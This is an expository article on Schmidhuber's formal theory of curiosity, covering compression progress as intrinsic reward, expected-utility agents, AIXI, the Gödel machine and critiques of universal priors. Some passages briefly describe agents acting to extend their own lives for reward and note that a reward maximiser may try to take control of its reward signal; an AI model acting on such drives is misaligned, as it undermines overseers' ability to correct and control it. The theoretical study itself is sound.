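# Schmidhuber's formal theory of curiosity

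## What the theory says and the ideas it rests on

The formal theory of curiosity mathematically describes an agent that explores because learning itself brings it reward. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a computer program or an infant. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist at the IDSIA laboratory in Lugano and at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, has worked on the theory since 1990. He proposes that an agent should receive reward whenever its model of the world improves, and that it should choose its actions to collect as much of this reward as possible, in addition to any reward it gets for finding food or finishing tasks.

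Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, illustrates the idea with coloured boxes. Every red box contains a geometric pattern that is new to the agent and easy to learn. Every blue box contains a generator of white noise, a signal with no order. When the agent opens a red box, it predicts the pattern badly at first, then learns to predict it well, and earns reward for the improvement. Its predictions of the noise in a blue box stay bad however long it watches, so it earns no reward there. After some experience with both colours, the agent can settle on the very simple rule of opening the next unopened red box.

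The rule applies to boxes whose contents the agent has never seen, which is why Schmidhuber uses the example. The agent can tell from a box's colour whether it will learn something from the contents. The example proves only that such foresight is possible in a world where colour reliably indicates what can be learned. A red box loses its value once the agent has learned the pattern inside, because the agent can't improve any further. Schmidhuber sees the same behaviour in babies, who get bored with things they already understand and with things they cannot understand at all.

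His agent has four parts:

- The predictor is a learned model of the agent's history, meaning every observation, action and reward so far. He also calls it the world model or, when it serves to shorten data, the compressor.
- A learning algorithm keeps improving the predictor.
- A measuring component compares the predictor before and after learning and issues intrinsic reward for the improvement.
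- The controller chooses the actions, and learns which of them tend to bring reward.

The controller only has to learn that opening red boxes brings reward, not understand the pattern inside them. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, stresses that this framework specifies the agent's objective but not how the agent pursues it. The predictor might be a simple linear formula or a large neural network, and the controller can use any method that learns from reward. This makes the theory very general, but it also means that whether a pattern is interesting depends on the predictor, because a pattern that one predictor learns in a minute may remain noise to another.

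In the same paper he advises the agent to store its entire raw history, because that history is its only basis for knowledge about the world. He thinks even a brain might be able to do this. A human life rarely lasts much longer than 3 × 10⁹ seconds. If a brain has 10¹⁰ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, every synapse holds six bits, and half the total capacity is free for raw data, the brain can store about 100,000 bits per second of life, roughly the data rate of a film at reasonable resolution. This is only an estimate of capacity and is not evidence that brains use it this way.

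### Reinforcement learning and the shortage of reward

The controller learns by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with trial and error. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces the field's simplest algorithms to an old idea from animal psychology, that animals become more likely to repeat actions that lead to satisfactory results. At each time step, the agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The agent can't tell from the reward which action would have been better. It has to find a policy, a rule linking situations to actions, that maximizes the total reward it expects in the future. Sometimes this means accepting a loss now for a larger gain later.

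In this scheme, reward usually comes from the environment, such as a negative number when a robot bumps into a wall. Schmidhuber calls this external reward. Barto argues that intrinsic reward, which comes from the agent's own learning, also fits the scheme. The "agent" of reinforcement learning is only the component of an animal or robot that learns from reward. Everything outside that component counts as its environment, including the part of the nervous system that produces reward signals. The same learning method can therefore use rewards for better predictions and rewards for food. Schmidhuber made this point in 1991, in a passage that Barto quotes, when he said that curiosity and boredom need no separate machinery.

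External reward is rare. For example, a machine with two buttons might pay out only after the right sequence of twenty presses. An agent that presses at random would succeed about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576) and get no reward until then. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) argues that an agent without external reward should try to find out how the world works, in the hope that this knowledge will bring external reward later. In the two-button example, this would help only if the presses had other effects, such as turning lights on and off, from which the agent could work out the mechanism.

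Schmidhuber's early complaint was narrower. Other researchers had already built systems that learned a model of their environment, but these gathered experience by makeshift methods such as random search. Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that they wasted time on parts of the world they already modelled well and on parts where further improvement was unlikely. Intrinsic reward was supposed to steer them away from both.

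Schmidhuber builds curiosity into the agent so that it does not have to discover for itself that exploration is useful. He grants that a perfect maximiser of external reward would discover this wherever it was true. But the ideal methods known to theory either cannot run on any computer or may run with enormous slowdowns, while a real agent can execute only so many instructions per second. He openly assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity harms the agent. The usefulness of curiosity is therefore a premise of the theory rather than a result.

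### Probabilities for unknown worlds

The agent starts out ignorant of the laws of its world, which Schmidhuber describes with a probability distribution μ. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. The distribution for a fair die gives each face a probability of 1/6. Given any history and any next action, μ gives the probability of each observation and reward that might follow.

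The agent knows at most that μ belongs to some class M of candidates. It can give each candidate a weight that expresses how plausible that candidate is. These weights form a second distribution, over environments.

Suppose there are just two candidates in the box example. A red box contains a learnable pattern with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. An agent that starts with equal weights expects a pattern in the first red box with probability 0.5. It opens the box and finds one. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the observation and then rescales, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. The agent now expects a pattern in the next red box with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.

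Schmidhuber lets M be as large as the set of all computable distributions, which in his view includes essentially every environment one could write a scientific paper about. No computer can compute the weighted average over a set that large, so it serves as an ideal, and practical agents use a predictor of limited power, such as a neural network. The true μ matters because the agent's utility, the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, depends on how the world actually responds.

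### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Compressing data without loss means writing them in fewer bits (zeros and ones) while still being able to recover the original exactly. Prediction helps because a code can use few bits for likely events and many for unlikely ones.

Suppose a sensor gives one of four readings, A, B, C or D. Without any knowledge of their frequencies, two bits per reading will do (00, 01, 10, 11), and a thousand readings take 2,000 bits. Now suppose a predictor learns that A occurs half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. The following code is better:

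| Reading | Probability | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

None of these codes is the beginning of another, so a decoder can split the stream without separators. The average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, so a thousand readings take about 1,750 bits. An event of probability q ideally takes log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 0.014 bits when q is 0.99. A code can approach this fraction of a bit by encoding many events together. In front of a blue box, all four readings are equally likely and independent of each other, so no code can average less than two bits per reading.

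A predictor that outputs a single outcome each time, without probabilities, can also compress the data. If it gets 990 of the thousand readings right, the agent needs to store only the ten errors, because the predictor can regenerate the rest. Each error takes ten bits to identify the step and two bits to give the correct reading, so the ten errors take about 120 bits in all.

The description length C(p,h) counts the bits needed to store the predictor p as well as whatever it fails to predict in the history h. Otherwise, a predictor that contained a copy of all thousand readings would score perfectly without learning any pattern. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, use this two-part count, which is the core of a statistical method called the minimum description length principle. If the table of frequencies above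 takes 50 bits to store, the total for the sensor data falls from 2,000 bits to 1,800. The 200 saved bits are the compression progress, and the more bits the agent saves, the larger its intrinsic reward.

### The limit of compression

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string on a given computer. A million digits of π have a very low complexity because a short program can print them all, even though they look random and each digit appears about equally often. A record of a million fair coin tosses will almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to describe most strings. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Schmidhuber uses this idea to define a pattern, calling data regular if some program significantly shorter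 than the data can reproduce them.

No general procedure can compute a string's Kolmogorov complexity exactly; it can only be approximated from above. The length of any program that prints the string is an upper bound, and finding a shorter program lowers that bound. But there is no general way to show that the shortest program has been found, because some shorter candidates may still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop.

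This does only limited harm to the theory, because the reward depends on the progress of an actual, limited predictor and not on its distance from the unknown optimum. Patterns that are too hard for the predictor bring no reward, and the controller stops pursuing them. Schmidhuber thinks physicists are in much the same position. If the history of the universe is computable, its simplest explanation is the shortest program that computes it, but nobody has a general method for finding that program. So physicists take a small part of the world and look for a law that compresses the observations better than the best law so far. Newton's law of gravity is in effect a short piece of code that greatly shortens the record of falling apples. Einstein's general relativity compresses the data further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

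### From the first curious agents to a general theory

Schmidhuber described his first curious agent in a 1990 technical report, the basis for the conference paper *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The agent had two neural networks, a world model and a controller that was rewarded for the world model's errors. In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), Schmidhuber later described this as a contest in which one network's loss is the other's gain. Such an agent can get stuck in front of noise, where the errors never end, so in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* he rewarded improvement in the world model instead. Variants followed in 1995 and between 1997 and 2002. *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006) introduced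 the general formulation, with a utility, a predictor of any kind and a choice of measures for its improvement. The 2007 and 2008 papers focused on compression, and the 2010 survey reviewed the two decades of work. Among related work by others, Barto points to Douglas Lenat's program AM, which in 1976 already directed its search by rules of thumb for what is interesting, and to the "exploration bonus" that Richard Sutton introduced in 1991.

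### How much the theory claims to explain

Schmidhuber means the theory to cover more than robots. In the 2007 lecture he postulates that "human or other intelligent agents function or should function" in this way. The claim that they do is a hypothesis about existing minds, while the claim that they should is advice to engineers. The advice can be judged by how well curious machines learn, but the hypothesis could be false even if the advice is excellent.

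According to the hypothesis, an infant moves its eyes, fingers and tongue to find out what happens, and the same drive later motivates physicists, artists and comedians. Listeners tire of a song after hearing it ten times in a row, but they also reject music whose structure they cannot pick up. They prefer a song with some regularity that is new to them and quick to learn. A joke, in Schmidhuber's view, combines familiar concepts in a way that reveals a connection the listener had not noticed, which makes the whole shorter to describe. On a web page for general readers, *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, he calls the intrinsic reward "fun". He also derives a form of consciousness from compression. Because the agent takes part in everything it does and observes, an efficient compressor will create an internal symbol for it, and he suggests calling the agent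 conscious whenever that symbol is active.

The two claims do not have equal support. Schmidhuber's early experiments in small artificial worlds showed that curious agents can learn faster than agents that explore at random. For people, he offers mostly illustrations and anecdotes. In the 2008 paper, he proposes giving people sequences with hidden patterns to anticipate, asking them how rewarding each moment feels, and checking whether the reward peaks when their predictions are improving fastest.

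## Utility as expected future reward in an unknown world

Schmidhuber's agent tries to collect as much reward as possible between the present moment and its death. Schmidhuber expresses this goal as a utility, which the agent tries to maximise at every time step t before its life ends at time T:

u(t) = E_μ[ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | h(≤t) ]

At each step the agent receives an input x(t) and a reward r(t), and performs an action y(t). These three values form h(t), and h(≤t) is the whole history so far. E_μ is the expectation, the average over all possible futures, each weighted by its probability under μ, the true distribution of the environment's responses. The vertical bar means "given", so the average covers only futures that continue the agent's actual history. If ten steps remain and each gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, the utility is 3. The sum leaves out past rewards because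 no action can change them.

The future also depends on what the agent itself will do, which the formula leaves implicit. Marcus Hutter, who worked at the same laboratory as Schmidhuber, makes this explicit in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). He defines the value of a policy as the total reward an agent can expect from following it, and the best agent as the one whose policy has the highest value. Hutter regards the problem as solved in principle if the agent knows μ, since a finite life allows only finitely many behaviours and one could compare them all. The difficulties are that the agent does not know μ and could not carry out so many comparisons.

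### One life, a long memory and no discounting

Many reinforcement learning experiments consist of repeated trials, such as games that a program restarts from the same position after losing. Schmidhuber's agent has a single life and no resets, so it cannot undo a fall off a cliff. Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that it also cannot try two complete ways of living and keep the better one, because testing the first would use up its whole life. The agent therefore has to predict how well a behaviour will do, often without having tried it.

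The utility depends on the entire history, not just the latest input. Traditional reinforcement learning usually makes the Markov assumption, that the current input contains everything relevant to the agent's next choice. This holds for a chess program whose input is the whole board, with a few exceptions such as castling rights, but it fails for a robot in a corridor of identical doors, which has to remember which one it came through. Schmidhuber therefore drops the assumption. But a full history never repeats, so the agent cannot learn the value of a situation simply by averaging over earlier visits to it.

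Schmidhuber also leaves out discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its size, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.00004. He says such weights distort the real rewards and denies that they simplify the mathematics. He can do without them because his agent's life is finite, but they solve a problem for agents that live forever. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a button that gives a reward only once, of size 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. An immortal agent that does not discount has no best policy here, because it always gains by waiting one more step. An agent that knows it will die at step T presses the button at step T.

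The agent may not know the length of that life, T, and its actions can change T. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot burns at least a litre of petrol per hour and has to find hidden depots to refuel. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime. It dies after 100 years, or sooner if the tank runs dry or the robot falls off a cliff. Nobody has to program it to protect itself, because a longer life means more reward.

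A thought experiment by Wyeth and Hutter shows how strong this effect can be. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time it ends the agent's life before the reward arrives. Over 100 steps without discounting, always choosing the safe action yields a total of 100, while always choosing the risky one yields an expected total of just under 2. The effect reverses when rewards are mostly negative, because living longer then lowers the sum and an early death becomes the best outcome. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter on such suicidal agents. Whether Schmidhuber's agent acts to stay alive therefore depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward, a choice that makes no difference when T is fixed.

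### Planning with a mixture of worlds

An agent that does not know μ cannot compute an average under μ. It can compute an average over its candidates instead. Call the distributions in the class M μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights the agent currently gives them. The mixture ξ predicts the next observation and reward as follows:

ξ(next | history, action) = w₁ μ₁(next | history, action) + w₂ μ₂(next | history, action) + …

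After each step, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as in the example of the red boxes. Only observations and rewards count as evidence, because the agent chose its own actions.

To plan, the agent works backwards from the end of its life. For every history that might exist just before the last step, it finds the action with the highest expected reward under ξ. It then moves back one step and finds the action that maximizes immediate reward plus the expected value of the best continuation, and repeats this until it reaches the present. Each imagined history has its own updated weights, so the plan accounts for what the agent would learn along the way and how it would use that knowledge.

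Suppose an agent has a red and a blue button. In world A, each press of red gives a reward of 1 and blue gives nothing. In world B, red gives nothing and each press of blue gives a reward of 0.6. The agent considers both worlds equally likely and has three steps left.

| Plan | Total in world A | Total in world B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always blue | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
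| Red once, then the button that pays | 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Blue once, then the button that pays | 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The best plan is to press red once and then choose later presses based on the evidence. Its expected reward is 0.6 higher than that of always pressing red, and the whole difference comes from using what the first press reveals.

In this example red also has the higher expected reward on the next step, so testing it sacrifices no immediate reward. If blue instead yields 0.6 in both worlds, three presses of blue yield a certain 1.8. Red yields only 0.5 on average at the first press, but trying it first still gives a higher expected total of 2.1. The planner gives up 0.1 on the first step because the result will improve its choices on the remaining two. With only one step left it would press blue, since it could no longer use the information.

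The ideal planner thus explores without any curiosity reward, and only as much as its remaining life justifies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) contrasts this with novelty bonuses, which reward an agent for unfamiliar observations whether or not those observations help it. An ideal planner stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, applies this method to every environment that a computer program can describe. It gives simpler environments more weight. If the shortest description of an environment takes K bits, its weight is 2^−K, so an environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description gets about a billionth. At each step, AIXI finds the plan with the highest expected reward up to some horizon, performs its first action, observes the result and plans again. *New Millennium AI and the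 Convergence of History* gives 2t as a typical horizon, where t is the current step, so AIXI plans as many steps ahead as it has already taken.

Hutter wanted to define the problem of artificial intelligence as much as to solve it. He observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but would not by itself produce a machine that can drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody had stated those tasks precisely. AIXI turns all these tasks into the single task of maximising expected reward in an unknown computable environment.

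Schmidhuber cites two theorems in its favour. The first is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The second is that the agent is self-optimising, meaning that its average reward approaches what an agent with full knowledge of μ would achieve, for every μ in M, provided that some policy can do this throughout M.

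AIXI cannot run on any computer, so Hutter designed a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for a limited time per step. Before it acts, it searches through proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. At each step it runs all the programs that passed and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. There can be up to 2^l such programs, or roughly 10³⁰ for l = 100, which is about twelve characters of text. Even if each program took just one operation, a machine that performs ten trillion operations per second would need about four billion years for a single action.

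### The Gödel machine

In Schmidhuber's own design, the Gödel machine, the utility takes into account the resources used for computing. The machine begins with a problem solver, which can be any existing learning method, and a program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial software, its assumptions about the environment and its utility. Whenever the searcher proves that a particular rewrite of the machine's code would yield higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine makes the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

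Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem rules out the possibility that such a machine accepts the first small improvement it finds and so misses a better one. If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching, so the utility of waiting includes the better rewrites it may find later. A proof that the rewrite has higher utility than waiting therefore also proves that switching now is better than holding out for an alternative.

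The theorem assumes that the utility can be written down formally and that the axioms are consistent. Consistent axioms can still be false, and a proof from a wrong description of the environment guarantees nothing about the real one. The machine must also ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and many other true statements have proofs too long to find in a lifetime.

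Schmidhuber argues that useful proofs can be short. An agent with an empty fridge might prove at 8:00 pm that it should leave for the shop before it closes at 8:30, without first working out the best route. A Gödel machine that starts with AIXItl could prove that it should stop the long preparatory search and press a lever that reliably gives reward. But the theorem sets no limit on the time before the first useful proof. Until then, the machine acts as its initial problem solver does, except that the proof search uses some of its computing time. In 2006 Schmidhuber wrote that no practical Gödel machine existed yet.

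In his 2010 survey, Schmidhuber considers an agent that can execute ten trillion operations per second and rarely receives external reward. Neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine shows its designer how best to use those operations, so in practice he relies on approximations and rules of thumb.

### What intrinsic reward is for

If an agent already follows the plan with the highest expected external reward, curiosity cannot increase that reward. A reward for learning will either leave the plan unchanged or pull the agent away from it. Suppose the two-button example has a third button, which shows a new, easily learned pattern and gives no external reward. The ideal planner never presses it, but a planner with a large enough reward for learning would use one of its three steps to do so. If it does this after finding the button that gives external reward, it loses 0.8 of that reward on average.

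Schmidhuber accepts this in the appendix to the 2007 paper, where he grants that a universal machine could find out for itself whether curiosity leads to more reward. He builds curiosity into agents that cannot perform the ideal computation. He notes in the 2006 paper that a world model may later help such agents find rewarding actions faster. On this account, intrinsic reward substitutes for planning that the agent cannot compute, and it is worth having when the knowledge it produces turns out to be useful often enough.

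He also uses the ideal machines in a different role, with AIXI or a Gödel machine as the controller and a predictor that keeps its limitations. If external reward is always zero, the sum in u(t) contains only intrinsic reward, and he calls the behaviour that maximises it "optimal pure curiosity behavior". Intrinsic reward is hard to maximise because the reward from any source shrinks as the predictor learns, and a good controller has to foresee this. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee optimal behaviour in such cases.

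The combination is strange because a controller that weighs every computable explanation of its history would often recognise a pattern long before its own predictor did. It would then keep showing the predictor things it had, in effect, already worked out. This agent is useful as a reference point for what is achievable, which is how Schmidhuber presents it, but it is a poor model of a mind that explores because it lacks knowledge.

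### How much depends on the prior

An agent's prior is the weight it gives each candidate world before it has seen anything. AIXI's prior depends on the length of programs, which depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal computer that runs them. The choice of computer matters little for compression and prediction, because changing it changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant number of bits and adds only a limited number of errors to a universal predictor's total. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect on AIXI is not limited in this way.

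Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as always pressing blue, there is a world that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of worlds while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first deviation. They construct a prior that gives this world a very large weight and keeps the weight of every other computable world above zero. While an agent with this prior follows the policy, its observations fit this world and the usual mixture equally well, so Bayes' rule never reduces this world's weight. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the agent will keep following the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from it, and that amount can be made as small as one likes.

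For example, a task might give a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy might get only every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy will always get a third of the possible reward, although it could get half on average by tossing a coin.

One can object that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the computers behind it are unnatural, but they have no general definition of a natural one. One might require that the chosen computer and some standard computer can imitate each other with short programs. But for a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic computer needs only seven additional bits to imitate the standard one. The length of the program for the reverse imitation depends mainly on how complicated the policy is, and "always press blue" is very simple. Someone would also still have to choose the standard computer.

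Leike and Hutter also showed that Pareto optimality is trivial in the class of all computable worlds, because every policy has it, even one that never does anything. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable world that gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent follows the policy at the first point where the two differ, and 0 for ever if it follows the rival. The rival does worse in that world, so it cannot be at least as good as the policy in every world.

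The theorem on self-optimisation does not help either, because it requires that some policy succeed in every world in M, and no policy does so if M contains all computable worlds. For example, one computable world might have two gates, with the left leading to permanent reward and the right to permanent misery, while another has the gates reversed. No policy can do well in both. Schmidhuber mentions the theorem's condition in 2007, but the class he has in mind for M fails it.

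A guarantee still holds for a narrower class of worlds if the agent looks further and further ahead. In these worlds, the Markov assumption holds and the agent can always get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Schmidhuber dropped very nearly these assumptions when he gave his agent a single life and an incomplete view of its surroundings.

In 2003, Hutter claimed to have strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he identified the main difficulty as finding a notion of optimality that is strong enough but that some agent can still satisfy. By 2015, he and Leike had concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of computer. This conclusion doesn't affect the formula for u(t), which refers to the true μ, but it undermines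 the claim that replacing μ with a mixture gives an agent that is optimal in some objective sense.

### Whether the ideal planner explores enough

Hutter had also conjectured that AIXI would, in the long run, act optimally on average in every computable environment, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it does not. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), which Hutter wrote with Tor Lattimore, calls this somewhat surprising because researchers normally assume that a Bayesian agent strikes the right balance between exploring and using what it knows.

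AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may learn nothing about the actions it avoids. If its prior makes a door look unpromising, it may never open the door, and then no observation will correct the prior. Leike and Hutter trace this to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more than later ones has to start using its knowledge soon, when it still knows little and relies mostly on its prior.

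Such an agent makes no mistake by its own standard, because it explores exactly as much as its beliefs justify. The planner in the two-button example would also never press red if it assigned world A a small enough probability and knew that blue gave a reward of 0.6 in both worlds. Orseau's theorem concerns infinite lifetimes, and Schmidhuber's agent dies at T, but bad priors are still a problem in a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy and any finite lifetime, there is a prior under which AIXI follows that policy until it dies.

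This weakens Schmidhuber's 2007 concession, because a universal machine can find out whether curiosity is useful only if its prior lets it explore. Researchers have responded by adding exploration to the ideal planner. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike recommends Lattimore's BayesExp agent, which approaches optimal average performance whatever computer defines its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a candidate world at random, with probability given by that world's current weight, and acts for a while as if it were real.

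Built-in curiosity could play a similar role, so it may be justified even without a shortage of computing power. However, the theorems cover BayesExp and Thompson sampling, not a reward for compression progress. BayesExp also sometimes has to take actions that it expects to lose it a great deal of reward, a danger that *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) attributes to every agent with such a guarantee.

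### Sums without a limit

Schmidhuber's formula allows rewards of any size, and his agent can extend its life. If the agent also uses a prior over all computable worlds, its expected future reward can fail to converge. Peter de Blanc published a first version of this argument in 2007. His 2009 paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends it to agents that interact with their environment step by step.

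Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to an endless list of worlds that offer utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each world adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit. A prior based on program length always contains such a list, because short programs can specify enormous numbers. The largest number that a program of n bits can specify grows faster than any computable function of n, while the program's probability shrinks only at a computable rate. De Blanc proves that if the utility is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. The agent then has no basis for preferring one action to another.

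He considers a bounded utility the simplest solution. For Schmidhuber's agent, it would be enough to limit both the reward per step and the lifespan, which is already limited to 100 years in the robot example. Limiting the reward per step alone is not enough, because the agent would live immensely long in some computable worlds. In their standard reward model, Wyeth and Hutter avoid the problem by using discount weights with a finite sum, which Schmidhuber rejected.

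De Blanc also mentions an exception that bears on curiosity. If the utility of a stream of observations equals its Kolmogorov complexity, expected utility stays finite even though utility has no upper limit, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. But an agent with this utility function would assign the highest utility to streams without any pattern, such as the white noise that Schmidhuber's agent finds boring.

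### Whether a sum of rewards can express a goal

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter cite work by Michael Bowling and colleagues identifying the conditions under which a discounted sum of rewards can represent an agent's preferences. They note that such results usually rely on the Markov assumption.

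A sum of rewards can express even goals that don't call for many small rewards along the way, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. In Schmidhuber's framework a reward may depend on the whole history, and life is finite, so the designer can give no reward until the end and then a single reward for the entire history. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine's only reward arrives at time T and equals 1 divided by the length of the best route found so far. Any numerical score for complete histories fits into the formula in the same way, although a reward that comes so late makes learning very hard.

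Taking the expectation of future reward is a more restrictive choice than summing it. Someone who cares most about avoiding disaster may prefer a plan with a lower average reward but a better worst case. Schmidhuber allows for this in the Gödel machine, whose utility can instead be worst-case performance or reward per unit of time.

The remaining difficulty is that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most questionable philosophical assumption in his paper, and compares it to supposing that people care about their perception of their family and friends rather than about the people themselves. Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI maximise a much wider class of utilities than sums of reward, partly because an agent that maximises reward may try to take control of the reward signal. But their utilities are also functions of the agent's history of actions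 and observations. Two worlds that produce the same history therefore have the same utility, even if they differ in something the agent never observes.

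## Intrinsic reward as improvement of the predictor

The utility u(t) adds up rewards without regard to their source, so Schmidhuber can make the agent curious without changing the formula. He splits the reward at each step into two parts:

r(t) = g(r_ext(t), r_int(t))

Here r_ext(t) is the external reward, r_int(t) is the intrinsic reward, and g is a function that combines them into one number. Schmidhuber usually uses the sum, g(a,b) = a + b. He concentrates on the purely curious agent, whose external reward is always zero.

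Adding intrinsic and external reward only makes sense if they share a scale. Intrinsic reward usually comes in bits, while external reward comes in units the designer chooses. If a robot gets 1 for each litre of petrol and 930 for learning a pattern on the wallpaper, it will give up 900 litres of petrol to learn the pattern. Schmidhuber describes g as weighing the two kinds of reward, so a designer could replace the plain sum with g(a,b) = a + 0.001b. But the theory includes no method for choosing the weight. A good weight would reflect how much external reward a saved bit eventually brings, which differs from bit to bit and depends on facts about the world that the agent has not yet learned.

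### Measuring the quality of a predictor

Before the agent can reward an improvement, it needs a number for how good its predictor is. The simplest is the summed squared error. For each past step, the agent takes the difference between its prediction and what it then observed, squares it, and adds up the results:

E(t) = ‖pred(2) − x(2)‖² + ‖pred(3) − x(3)‖² + … + ‖pred(t) − x(t)‖²

A prediction of 3 followed by an observation of 5 adds 4 to the sum of squared errors. This measure is convenient because neural networks commonly learn by reducing squared error. However, it ignores the size of the predictor, so a stored copy of the history would score perfectly. It also depends on the units, so recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the error, and any reward based on it, by 10,000.

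The description cost C(p,h) avoids both problems by counting the bits needed for both the predictor and its errors. In his 2007 and 2008 papers, Schmidhuber writes it as the length of a single program that reproduces the whole history, so the program has to contain any exceptions to its own rules. In the 2010 survey, he counts the predictor and the exceptions separately. In his example, the predictor is a three-dimensional simulation of the agent's surroundings. C(p,h) is then the number of bits needed to specify all the polygons and surface textures, plus the bits for everything the agent saw that the simulation got wrong. Adding a polygon is worthwhile if it removes more bits of error than it takes to specify.

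Few predictors have such an obvious length. In *On Learning to Think* (2015), Schmidhuber suggests rough estimates for neural networks. One can estimate the bits needed to record the prediction errors by assuming that they follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero, so that large errors are less probable and take more bits than small ones. One can estimate the size of the network by multiplying the number of non-zero weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) by a fixed number of bits per weight. A network with 10,000 weights at 8 bits each would take up 80,000 bits, so it would compress the history only if its predictions saved more than that.

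Schmidhuber includes the size of the network to stop it from finding "patterns" in noise, but counting the weights does not always prevent this. Training a network of fixed size usually doesn't change the number of weights, so the estimated size stays at 80,000 bits. If the network memorises 1,000 coin tosses, the bits needed to correct its errors fall from 1,000 to almost none, and it appears to have made progress on pure noise. Schmidhuber's alternative estimate helps by assigning more bits to large weights. He also proposes starting with a small network, then adding and removing connections, and keeping only the changes that reduce the total number of bits.

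Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that an estimate based on storing all the weights can also greatly overstate how much information a network contains, especially if the network is large and has learned from little data. Schmidhuber likewise concedes that a short program might be able to compute all the weights. In practice, the number of "saved bits" therefore depends on how the designer counts them as well as on the predictor.

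The description cost ignores running time. A program that takes a year to reproduce the history scores as well as one of the same length that takes a second. Schmidhuber therefore offers a third measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time τ:

C_τ(p,h) = C(p,h) + log₂ τ(p,h)

Saving one bit now counts as much as halving the running time. The formula comes from the theory of universal search, which tries all programs and gives each one a share of the time that halves with every additional bit of length. Finding a program of l bits that runs for τ steps takes roughly 2^l × τ steps, and the logarithm of this is l + log₂ τ.

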